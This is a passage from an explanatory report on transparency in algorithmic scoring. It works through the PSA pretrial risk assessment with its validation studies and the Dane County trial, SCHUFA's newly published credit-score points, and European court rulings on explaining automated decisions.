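| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind |
| Earlier felony conviction | (as above) | 1 | (as above) |
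| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed hearings, past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearing, longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A second table converts the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
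|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-to-appear points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| New-arrest points | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

For violence, the judge sees only a yes-or-no flag, which goes up at four points.

### One defendant, scored by hand

A hypothetical 24-year-old man arrested for shoplifting has an earlier theft charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction, for which he paid a fine, and one missed hearing last year. On the new-arrest scale he gets 3 points for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing, a total of 5, which converts to a score of 4. On the failure-to-appear scale the same three facts give him 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which also converts to a score of 4. His 2 points for violence are too few for a flag.

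Suppose the court had dismissed the theft charge a month earlier and the clerk was looking at an old record. Without the pending charge, his new-arrest total falls from 5 to 2 and his new-arrest score from 4 to 2. His failure-to-appear total falls from 4 to 3, but his failure-to-appear score stays at 4. His lawyer can work this out in the courtroom and tell the judge how the mistake changed his scores. Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner who found a wrong answer on his COMPAS questionnaire, could not work out how it had affected his score.

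Anyone can also see the rule's oddities. If the man were 22, he would have 7 points and a score of 5, so the formula treats a person's risk as dropping on their 23rd birthday. It also counts three pending cases the same as one. A critic can object to either feature without first proving that it exists. With COMPAS, Rudin and colleagues had to infer the shape of the age curve from a scatter of scores, and could not confirm it.

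Publication also carries little risk of gaming, because by the time of the hearing a defendant can't change past convictions or missed court dates. The tables don't show, however, how the researchers got from 1.5 million records to 3 points for a pending charge and only 1 for a felony conviction. Anyone who wants to know whether those numbers are right has to test them on other cases.

### Testing the points county by county

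Because the points are public, researchers can score people whom no court ever assessed. Before San Francisco adopted the PSA in 2016, Christopher Lowenkamp applied it to 15,876 of the city's old cases. Skog and Lacoe, in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, later checked the scores staff had given to people released before trial. Another team scored everyone booked into the jail in Thurston County, Washington, in 2017 and 2018, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research*.

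Such studies usually report the area under the curve, or AUC. Like ProPublica's accuracy figure for COMPAS, it is the share of pairs of defendants that the score ranks correctly; guessing would score 0.5. Zottola and colleagues use benchmarks of 0.55 to 0.63 for "fair" and 0.64 to 0.70 for "good". These standards are modest, since a "good" tool may still rank about a third of pairs wrongly.

| Place and sample | AUC, failure to appear | AUC, new arrest | Findings by race |
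|---|---|---|---|
| Thurston County, Washington (3,066 people) | 0.67 | 0.68 | No significant difference in accuracy |
| San Francisco (9,881 cases) | 0.63 | 0.62 | The same new-arrest score meant similar arrest rates across races; the failure-to-appear score failed this test |
| Pennington County, South Dakota (4,570 cases) | 0.55 | 0.63 | Failure to appear: 0.64 for white people, 0.48 for Native Americans. New arrest: 0.65 and 0.61 |

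In Pennington County, Native Americans with higher failure-to-appear scores tended to be more likely to attend all their hearings, the opposite of what the score is meant to predict. They made up 63 percent of the sample, and the share who attended every hearing rose from 43 percent at a score of 1 to 60 percent at a score of 6. Among white people, it fell from 84 to 53 percent. Zottola and colleagues advised the county to stop using this score to set release conditions. Part of the reversal may come from the county's records, which note only the first failure in each case. Somebody arrested before missing a hearing therefore counts as having appeared, which could make high scorers look more reliable than they were.

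The same score can also mean very different risks in different places. In San Francisco, 33 percent of people with the lowest new-arrest score were arrested again, compared with 10 percent in the national data that Arnold Ventures used to validate the tool. At the highest score, the figures were 74 and 55 percent. The PSA still ranked San Franciscans in roughly the right order, but a judge who relied on the national rates would have badly underestimated their risk.

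Some of the variation comes from the inputs. Lowenkamp had only San Francisco's own records, and 76 percent of his sample scored 1 or 2 for failure to appear. Staff who used statewide records gave those scores to 50 percent. Skog and Lacoe think the main reason is that the local files did not include hearings missed in other counties.

Skog and Lacoe could also test each factor separately. A pending charge adds a point to the failure-to-appear score, and people with pending charges did miss more hearings. But once the researchers accounted for the other factors, a pending charge made no difference to attendance. This suggests that the point doesn't improve predictions in San Francisco, though it may be useful elsewhere.

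None of these studies shows whether the PSA is better than COMPAS. ProPublica's 63.6 percent for COMPAS in Broward County is close to the PSA's 0.62 in San Francisco, but the people, outcomes and follow-up periods all differed. A fair test needs both scores for the same defendants. Any researcher with the court files can calculate the PSA, but the COMPAS scores have to come from an agency that uses the software.

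Risk scores are easier to compare when their rules are public. In a 2023 study that Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research summarises, Matthew DeMichele and colleagues compared the standard new-arrest scale, which counts a person's lifetime convictions and sentences, with versions that counted only those from the previous one to ten years. The shorter histories put fewer Black people in the high-risk group and predicted arrests just as well. Because the versions differed only in the period they covered, the researchers could attribute the change to the shorter histories.

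### From a score to a recommendation

A score of 4 does not specify what a judge should do. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, local officials have to write a Release Conditions Matrix, which matches each combination of scores with conditions of release, before a court starts using the PSA. An earlier version, the Decision-Making Framework, could also recommend against release. Arnold Ventures has dropped that option, but San Francisco still had it when Skog and Lacoe wrote. They point out that such policies are based on how much risk local officials will tolerate rather than on data.

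San Francisco's framework recommends either no release or one of three levels of supervision, which range from reminders about hearings to intensive case management. It also has two lists of charges that override the scores. A charge on the first list raises the recommended supervision by one level. A charge on the second, which includes several firearm offences, leads to a recommendation against release even for someone with the lowest scores. These overrides changed the recommendation for 26 percent of the people who were later released and 33 percent of those who stayed in jail until their case ended. An outsider who knows the points but not the lists would often predict the wrong recommendation.

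Judges can also ignore the recommendation. In San Francisco, they released people by the first court hearing in 70 percent of the cases where the framework recommended it, and kept people in jail in 73 percent of the cases where it did not. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in four Utah counties in which judges were much harsher than the tool. When they could not see the PSA, 52.7 percent of all cases ended in cash bail although the tool would have recommended release without cash bail. When they could see the PSA, the figure was 46.1 percent.

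### The Dane County trial

Dane County in Wisconsin tested whether the PSA improves decisions. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing there for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. The court commissioner called it "a close call", followed the PSA and released him on a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no payment.

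From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, chance determined whether the commissioner saw the PSA at all. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. If the number ended in an even digit, the commissioner received a printout with the scores, the defendant's record and the recommendation. If it was odd, there was no printout. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, with twelve months of follow-up:

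| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| New crime, all cases | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |

The commissioner's mistakes are hard to count because nobody knows what the people who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) addressed this by comparing random groups. About the same share of each group would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. With the PSA, the share who got a signature bond and committed no new crime rose by 0.7 percentage points, so the share who got cash bail unnecessarily must have fallen by about as much. The share who got a signature bond and committed a new crime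 fell by 1.1 points. By this simple count, the PSA prevented fewer than two mistakes per hundred cases, and with groups of this size that difference could easily be due to chance.

The commissioner departed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases without the printout and 25 percent with it, mostly to be more lenient. In September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues published the latest analysis, using a slightly updated version of the same first-year data. They found no significant improvement in decisions from showing the PSA, and estimated that following every recommendation automatically would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did. However, the recommendations depend on Dane County's own framework as well as on the points, so the excess may come from the cutoffs the county chose.

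*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the full 30 months. The printout changed some decisions. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58 percent without it. But the printout had no significant effect on new crimes, missed hearings, days in jail or racial disparities.

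Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The PSA did not separate high risks from low ones very well in Dane County, where people with different failure-to-appear scores missed hearings at similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect, since they estimate that it changes the behaviour of only about 5 percent of the people arrested. If so, even a perfect score could not have done much good. Before these findings were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 the county would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody.

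### An open score built on arrest records

The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American group that campaigns to keep unconvicted people out of jail, supported risk assessments for years but changed its mind in February 2020. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) says that there is no pretrial justice without racial justice. The group's main objection applies to both open and secret formulas. The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* quotes it as saying that the tools are "derived from data reflecting structural racism and institutional inequity".

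The points table shows how this could happen. Suppose two men both carry drugs, but the police heavily patrol only one man's neighbourhood and arrest only him. If the police later arrest both men for something else while his drug case is open, he gets 3 extra points. That would move the man in the shoplifting example from a 2 to a 4. Skog and Lacoe cite figures showing that Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for drug offences, although both groups use and sell drugs at similar rates.

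A validation study may well miss this problem, because the outcome the score predicts is also an arrest. If heavy policing gives a man a higher score and then makes his next arrest more likely, the prediction will look accurate. In San Francisco, Black people were more likely than white people to stay in jail until their cases ended, but the difference disappeared when Skog and Lacoe compared people with the same PSA scores. They found no sign that judges treated Black and white people with equal scores differently, but caution that unequal policing and prosecution can lead to unequal scores.

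*The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2022) defends the tools against the organisations that had turned against them. Much of the supporters' evidence comes from places that released more people after adopting the PSA. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the release rate for people charged with felonies rose from 72 to 81 percent, while the share who stayed free of new arrests remained at about 83 percent. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research says that the studies so far do not link the PSA to wider racial disparities. It acknowledges that most places made other reforms at the same time, so these studies can't show what the PSA did by itself. In the Dane County trial, which could isolate its effect, the PSA made racial disparities neither better nor worse.

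The two sides also differ over what to compare the score with. Judges who don't have the PSA still see criminal records. In the Utah trial, for example, they could look up a defendant's history online whether or not they had the score. Without the PSA, judges would therefore still see arrest data, and each could weigh it differently without publishing any points. The Pretrial Justice Institute doesn't consider that a reason to build the same data into a formula. In *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights takes a position in between, accepting such tools only if independent data scientists regularly retest them, local communities oversee them, and the tools never recommend detention.

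## SCHUFA: a credit score that went from secret weights to published points

For years SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, kept the weights of its scores secret, as equivant does with COMPAS. In March 2026 it introduced a new score with published points that anyone can add up, as with the PSA. SCHUFA applies the new score to the same people and largely the same files, so readers can see what publication changed.

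SCHUFA is a private company owned mostly by German banks, according to a Handelsblatt report republished by BIIA, a trade association. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) dates its founding to 1927, when firms wanted to tell each other which customers paid. It now holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, and some 11,000 companies can consult it. A bank may ask for a score before it grants a loan, a phone company before it signs a contract, and an online shop before it sends goods on account. Landlords often want to see a SCHUFA report too.

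### Several secret scores for each person

Under the old system, SCHUFA calculated separate scores for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecommunications companies, retailers and mail-order firms. SCHUFA explains that it assigned each person to statistical groups of people whose files had looked similar in the past. It named five types of data that it could use:

- earlier payment defaults;
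- the number, type and size of a person's current credit commitments;
- credit applications and new contracts in the past year;
- the length of the person's credit history;
- general data, such as date of birth and number of addresses.

This is less than Northpointe disclosed about COMPAS. Northpointe published an equation without the weights, whereas SCHUFA named kinds of information that "can" count but didn't say how it combined them. Writers disagree on how many facts the old scores used. Logan gives 250 in *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*, and Hesse (2026) gives about 100 in *Neuer Schufa-Score*. Because SCHUFA disclosed so little, people speculated about the rest. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, mentions a suspicion that SCHUFA looked at people's divorces and the make of their car.

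People who asked SCHUFA for their own score received a "base score", a percentage that the company had provided since 2008 as a general guide. Huertas notes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that it did not match the industry scores that creditors used. Someone with a good base score could be refused a phone contract because of a worse industry score that they had never seen.

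Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, was not checking the calculation either, because it does not supervise credit bureaus or monitor how they calculate scores (*Role of supervisors in the use of credit scores*, 2019).

### What OpenSCHUFA could infer

In early 2018 two campaign groups, the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch, tried to reconstruct the formula from outside. Their project, OpenSCHUFA, relied on the fact that everyone in Germany has the right to a free copy of their own SCHUFA data. Volunteers requested their reports and donated them through a website. The Open Knowledge Foundation counted more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA in ten months, but only about 3,000 donated reports.

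One reason for the low return was that SCHUFA sent the reports by post, weeks after the request, and donors had to photograph and upload them. Patrick Stotz, a data journalist at Der Spiegel, described the process in the Columbia Journalism Review article *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019). The organisers could not remind donors to upload their reports because they had not collected email addresses, in order to protect donors' anonymity.

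Journalists at Der Spiegel and Bayerischer Rundfunk, a public broadcaster, used text recognition to turn the photographs into data. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* says they analysed roughly 2,000 reports, although the headline of Spiegel's account of the method gives 2,800. The journalists stressed that the donors were not representative of the population.

They found that SCHUFA rated some people as a higher risk although it had no negative information about them. SCHUFA had at most three pieces of information about almost a quarter of the people in the data, yet it gave them scores to two decimal places, such as 97.41 percent. Older people, women and people who had seldom moved tended to score better.

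People without debts or defaults could get bad scores, and the Open Knowledge Foundation concluded from this that the algorithm was "error-prone". That doesn't follow, because the imaginary bank's loan rule also refuses some applicants with no missed payments, and those refusals may be justified by the risk. To find out whether SCHUFA's low scores were mistakes, the journalists would have needed to know which of these people later failed to pay, and a credit report can't show that.

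The evidence about versions is stronger because it doesn't depend on information about later payments. Until May 2018, the free reports listed several versions of the same industry score. In one case, AlgorithmWatch reports, versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10 percent for the same person. Some people scored worse under the newer version and others under the older one. SCHUFA planned to retire version 1 in June 2018 and version 2 a year later, but until then each company could choose which version to use. A customer's score therefore depended partly on whether the bank had updated its contract with SCHUFA, which is unrelated to whether the customer pays bills.

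The project did not recover the formula. The organisers had planned to recruit more donors from groups missing from the sample, but in May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect and SCHUFA started putting less in its free reports, leaving out the scores for the different versions. The regulation was meant to give people more access to their data, but under SCHUFA's reading of it, the reports no longer contained enough for the researchers to use.

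Even with more donations, OpenSCHUFA might not have been able to work out the scoring rule. Unlike the outsider at the imaginary bank, it did not know the form of the rule and could not choose whose data it received. A 23-year-old donor is likely to also have a short credit history and a recent move, so any of the three could explain a low score. The Open Knowledge Foundation acknowledged that its data could not show exactly how each factor affected the score, or whether SCHUFA counted the factors separately or in combination.

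In 2022 SCHUFA put a score simulator online that let people try more than 1,800 combinations of answers. Its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, said the simulator made the scoring principle comprehensible for the first time. As Basic Thinking (2022) pointed out, the formula stayed secret, and SCHUFA itself said the result was a simulation and not the user's personal score.

### Twelve criteria and 999 points

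SCHUFA had planned to launch the new score in late 2025 but waited until more companies had switched to it. By then, European court rulings had strengthened people's right to an explanation of such scores. The new score runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. Consumers and companies see the same number.

The table lists all twelve criteria. SCHUFA explains the points for each criterion on a separate web page. The figures for credit lines, new instalment loans and remaining terms are the end values from Jäger's summary of those pages. The last column shows the points for an invented customer, Lena, who rents a flat, pays her bills and moved eight months ago.

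| Criterion | Published points | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment defaults | 264 for none; for a settled default 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two | None: 264 |
| 2. Age of oldest bank contract | 0 when new, 3 after three months, 12 after one year, 23 after four, 49 after ten, 69 after twenty; 18 without one | Ten years: 49 |
| 3. Age of oldest credit card | 0 when new, 14 after six months, 23 after one year, 59 after five, 74 after ten, 81 after fifteen; 24 without one | Six years: 59 |
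| 4. Time at current address | 0 at first, 6 after seven months, 63 after ten years, 75 after fifteen, 94 after twenty | Eight months: 6 |
| 5. Age of newest credit line (a flexible loan) | 0 if under one year; 36 if over two years, or without one | None: 36 |
| 6. Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past twelve months | 117 for none, 82 for one, 44 for two, 0 for more | One: 82 |
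| 7. Inquiries from outside banking, past twelve months | 99 for none or one, 71 for two, 40 for three, 0 for more | Two: 71 |
| 8. Instalment loans taken out, past twelve months | 66 for none, down to 0 for three or more | None: 66 |
| 9. Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 for up to three years or no loan, down to 0 for more than six years | No loan: 61 |
| 10. Credit status | 0 for an open or badly ended instalment loan, 9 for none, 19 for one repaid | None: 9 |
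| 11. Mortgage, or guarantee for one | 55 with, 0 without | Without: 0 |
| 12. Identity check on record | 38 with, 0 without | With: 38 |
| **Total** | **100 to 999** | **741** |

According to Expatica, a website for people living abroad, SCHUFA classes a total score of 776 or more as "outstanding", 709 to 775 as "good", 642 to 708 as "acceptable" and anything lower as "sufficient". Lena's score falls in the "good" range.

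She can also work out what would change her score. If she had stayed in her old flat, where she had lived for twelve years, she would have 63 points for her address instead of 6, and her total would be 798, which is "outstanding". If she now applies for another credit card, her points for bank inquiries fall from 82 to 44 and her total to 703, which is "acceptable". And if SCHUFA has the wrong date for her move, she can work out how many points she loses because of the mistake.

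Anyone can also check the rule for odd effects. Somebody who has never had a credit card gets 24 points for the third criterion and loses them when they take out their first card. The bank's inquiry takes off another 35 points if it is the only one that year, so the new card lowers the score by 59 points. A year later the inquiry no longer counts and the card adds 23 points, leaving the score one point lower than before. A mortgage adds 55 points, while an open instalment loan for furniture adds none. SCHUFA explains that banks check mortgage applicants especially carefully and that people with mortgages default less often.

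The published points also allow outsiders to check some of SCHUFA's claims about its score. The company says it has cut the weight of inquiries from 40 percent in the old bank score to around 20 percent. Criteria 6 and 7 together offer 216 of the 999 points, or 21.6 percent, so the new figure is about right, but nobody outside the company can check the old one.

Anyone who wants to reproduce a score exactly also needs some rules that don't fit into a table of points. If a default is still open, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the company only that a default exists. Several bank inquiries within 28 days count as one, and so do several inquiries from outside banking. For the address criterion, SCHUFA allows 30 extra days after the first year, so a person who moved in one year and 30 days ago still gets 6 points and gets more the next day.

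The published points seem to have at least one gap. SCHUFA says that an inquiry from a debt collector lowers the score for twelve months, but its list of points for payment defaults doesn't cover this case. A person in this position would have to look up the result in SCHUFA's free online account, which shows customers how it calculated their score.

### The same file in a different class

According to company figures that Huertas reports, 83 percent of people stayed in the same class when the new score replaced the old one. Nine percent moved up and 8 percent moved down, mostly from "outstanding" to "good". If these percentages apply to everyone in SCHUFA's files, more than five million people dropped a class without having done anything.

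A change of this kind doesn't mean the new score is wrong. The previous generation dated from 2016, and SCHUFA gives good reasons for replacing it, such as the spread of very small loans and of comparison websites, which used to trigger an inquiry for every credit card a customer looked into. But the people affected can't find out why their scores changed. Lena can see that her recent move lost her many points under the new rule, but SCHUFA never published the old weights, so she doesn't know how much a move counted before. She therefore can't tell whether the move, her inquiries or something else explains the difference.

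The numbers themselves are not comparable either. Huertas warns that a former score of 98.5 percent does not become 985 points.

Both the old and new scores are currently in use. SCHUFA reports that around 25 percent of the companies that had used its industry scores, including eight of its 100 largest score customers, have adopted the new score. It expects about half of them to have done so by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Two companies can therefore still get different scores for the same person on the same day, as OpenSCHUFA found in 2018. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia told Jäger that it is unclear in the meantime which score a company is using and how it is produced.

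### What customers complained about

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, reviewed complaints about the new score that local advice centres had recorded between March and May 2026. Its review, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), is qualitative and draws on detailed descriptions of especially striking cases. Satisfied customers don't usually visit an advice centre, and vzbv cautions that the cases don't show how common such problems are.

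Many of the complaints concern the changeover. People reported that they had fallen from "outstanding" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although their finances and payment habits had not changed. One said that the old system had raised his rating and the new one had lowered it sharply a day later. Some asked SCHUFA why and got only general information about the procedure. One had received no answer about a month after writing.

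An outsider can use the published points to look into some of these cases. One man had more than 300,000 euros available and no debts, and felt wronged by a score of 695. None of the twelve criteria measures savings or income, so he got no points for his money. Not borrowing can't fully explain his score, because a person with no overdraft, credit card, loan or mortgage gets 18, 24, 9 and 0 points for criteria 2, 3, 10 and 11, and can still reach 826 in total, which is "outstanding". The man must have lost at least another 131 points in other ways, perhaps through a recent move and several credit checks.

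Other customers found it illogical that moving house, switching to a cheaper provider or not having a credit card should count against them. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one asked. SCHUFA says that, statistically, people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties. It does not publish the statistics, so even customers who accept the connection cannot judge whether it justifies a difference of 94 points.

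The complaint about switching is partly right. A customer who changes phone company once a year loses no points if this causes the only inquiry from outside banking, because the first such inquiry doesn't lower the score. Changing banks lowers it more. Suppose a customer's only bank contract is a ten-year-old current account with an overdraft, and they move to a bank with lower fees. Once the old account no longer counts, they have lost 84 points, 49 for the account's age and 35 for the new bank's inquiry. SCHUFA says it is working on solutions for people who switch contracts, as vzbv acknowledges.

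Customers also objected that they can't control how many companies check their credit. SCHUFA confirms that each company decides whether to run a check, so two people who buy the same sofa on account may end up with different scores because only one shop ran one.

A 22-year-old complained that the score treats the normal circumstances of young people as risks. Age is not one of the twelve criteria, although Huertas's list wrongly includes it, but criteria 2, 3 and 4 offer 244 points for things that take fifteen or twenty years to build up. SCHUFA replied to such criticism that two thirds of 18- to 25-year-olds are "good" or "outstanding" and that a score can improve quickly. The points make this plausible, since a 22-year-old with a four-year-old account, no credit card, no loans, a verified identity and a new address can have 737 points, which is "good". But a single application for another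 account would reduce this to 702, which is "acceptable", so a young person has little room for ordinary changes. In August 2026 a consumer advice centre likewise told the Ostfriesen-Zeitung that the complaint was only partly justified (*Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*).

Correcting an error can be harder than finding it. One man told SCHUFA that it had the wrong start date for his current address. He reported that the company would correct the date only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and that it did not tell him where it had got the date. Under the old score, he might never have learned that the date affected his rating.

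### Changing behaviour to protect points

Some people told the advice centres that they felt forced to consider their score before changing provider or signing a contract. SCHUFA wants people to be able to influence the score, which Huertas lists as one of the four principles behind its design. The company advises people to pay bills on time, take out one large loan instead of several small ones, and keep financial products for a long time. It also suggests making all applications for a new account or card within a short period, because they then count only once.

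Paying bills on time changes the behaviour the score is meant to predict, but following the advice about timing is closer to gaming the score. Someone who applies for one card on 1 March and another on 20 March has one inquiry on record and gets 82 points. If the second application comes on 5 April, it counts separately and the person gets 44, though only the date has changed. SCHUFA could fairly reply that comparing offers is sensible and not a sign of trouble, so the 28-day rule removes a false alarm. But someone desperate for credit can make ten applications within 28 days and look no riskier than someone who made one.

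It is too early to tell whether such adjustments will make the score less accurate. Even if they don't, they can cost people money, for example if someone stays with an expensive bank to protect their points.

### What SCHUFA has not published

Nobody outside SCHUFA can check how the company arrived at the points. SCHUFA selected the twelve criteria from about 250 candidates, according to BIIA, but the company has not explained why a clean payment record is worth 264 points and a mortgage 55. Independent researchers could test the PSA's points against court records, but the records of who repaid a loan belong to SCHUFA and its customers.

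There also appears to be no published figure for how accurately the new score predicts defaults, or how its accuracy compares with that of the old scores. Huertas reports that SCHUFA says accuracy remains high and that corporate customers have confirmed this in their own tests, but he gives no number. He also warns that with so few criteria the score may distinguish less finely between customers, and advises firms to consider whether they need additional data. SCHUFA switched from percentages to points for clarity, but points alone are harder to check. If a score of 97 percent means a 97 percent chance of payment, about three in a hundred people with that score should default, and someone with the records could check whether they do. Nobody can check a score of 741 this way unless SCHUFA also publishes the default rate that goes with it.

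Lena doesn't know whether 741 points will get her a loan, either. Each lender sets its own minimum score, and banks also consider income and expenses, which are not in SCHUFA's formula. A lender could require 700 points for a car loan and 780 for a larger loan without telling its customers.

In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA also offers other credit ratings besides the published score, some of them more complex. One is a separate mortgage score, as Hesse notes. Companies can also request additional credit data, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026), and SCHUFA has defended itself against the charge that it is less transparent than it claims. If a bank bases its decision on the mortgage score, a customer who has added up the twelve criteria has again calculated a score that the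 bank did not use.

The law may also apply to these ratings. *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) reports that since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what most influences its score. In its June review, vzbv had asked whether the new rules would reliably cover every score that credit bureaus sell to companies.

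## Three courts on what must be disclosed: principles, weights or program code

SCHUFA chose to publish the points of its new score, but it still sells other scores whose points are secret. Anyone turned down by a lender because of one of those scores has to rely on the law to find out why. Three European courts have ruled on how much the law requires to be disclosed, each for a different part of a decision system. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the principles behind an Austrian credit score. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in September 2025 on the program code used to decide who gets cheaper electricity, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in October 2026 on the weights in SCHUFA's older scores.

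In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court let the maker of COMPAS keep its weights secret and required only a warning to judges. The European courts were less willing to accept secrecy, but they differed a good deal in what they ordered.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from leaving a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person entirely to a computer unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law that permits it. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit bureaus used to argue that these rules applied to their customers and not to them, because a bureau only calculates a score and the bank decides what to do with it.

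The CJEU examined this argument in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it a poor score. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA told her what it was and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The lender could not have explained the score either, because SCHUFA had not told it how the calculation worked. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares the position of people like her to a game of ping-pong, in which the bank points to SCHUFA and SCHUFA points back to the bank.

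In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always leads a bank to refuse a loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the CJEU reasoned, the applicant would have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which can't explain how SCHUFA calculated the score. So SCHUFA has to explain its scores where lenders rely on them heavily, and it can calculate such scores only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies.

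The ruling did not settle what an explanation must contain. It also did not say how a rejected customer, who cannot see the bank's internal procedures, could show that the bank had relied on the score.

### Principles: what Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to explain

The CJEU took up the first of these problems in case C-203/22. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes, though, that the customer, whom the court calls CK, had a good credit score.

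An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving CK meaningful information about the logic of the check, or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't. The decision was final, but the Vienna city authority that was supposed to enforce it thought the company had already told CK enough, so she got no further explanation. She went back to court, and the court asked the CJEU exactly what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

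The CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. A general brochure about credit scoring would therefore not be enough. The explanation must give her enough information to challenge the decision.

The court held that merely communicating an algorithm does not meet this standard either, because it is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A rejected applicant who received the several million weights of a neural network would not understand the decision any better, so a company that discloses every parameter may still owe the customer an explanation. The holding may seem too strict for the imaginary bank's loan rule, because an applicant can calculate 20 + 5 × years − 15 × missed payments by hand.

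The court suggested that a company could tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A company can do this even for a system that nobody understands, by altering one input and running the program again. But the answer may reveal very little about the rule. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant with six years as a customer and one missed payment, who scores 35. It could truthfully say that the applicant would have got the loan without the missed payment. This would also be true under the rival rule with the extra term −4 × years × missed payments, where the applicant scores 11.

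Under the bank's rule, however, the applicant needs only one more year to reach 40. Under the rival rule, each further year adds only one point, so the applicant would have to wait another 29 years. Applicants can tell which rule applies only if the company also reports what an extra year would have done. What they learn therefore depends on which changes the company chooses to report, and the CJEU did not prescribe any.

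The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records that the Austrian judges were also concerned with how anyone could verify an explanation's accuracy. That problem is hard to separate from trade secrecy, because the obvious way to verify an explanation is to compare it with the formula.

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a credit score fit this definition fairly well. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to information about themselves if disclosure would endanger a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, published by datenschutz notizen, identifies the Austrian rule as section 4(6) of the Data Protection Act.

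A company can still claim that part of the explanation is secret, but it can no longer decide that question itself. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. A judge could then have an expert recalculate the score and compare the result with the company's explanation, even if CK never saw the weights. She would be relying on the expert's check, which would give her better grounds for trust than the company's word alone.

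### Weights: SCHUFA before the Federal Court of Justice

In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's score formula as a trade secret. Under the data protection law of the time, people could learn which of their data SCHUFA had used but not how much each item counted. The GDPR replaced that law in 2018, and four people went to court to find out whether SCHUFA could still withhold this information.

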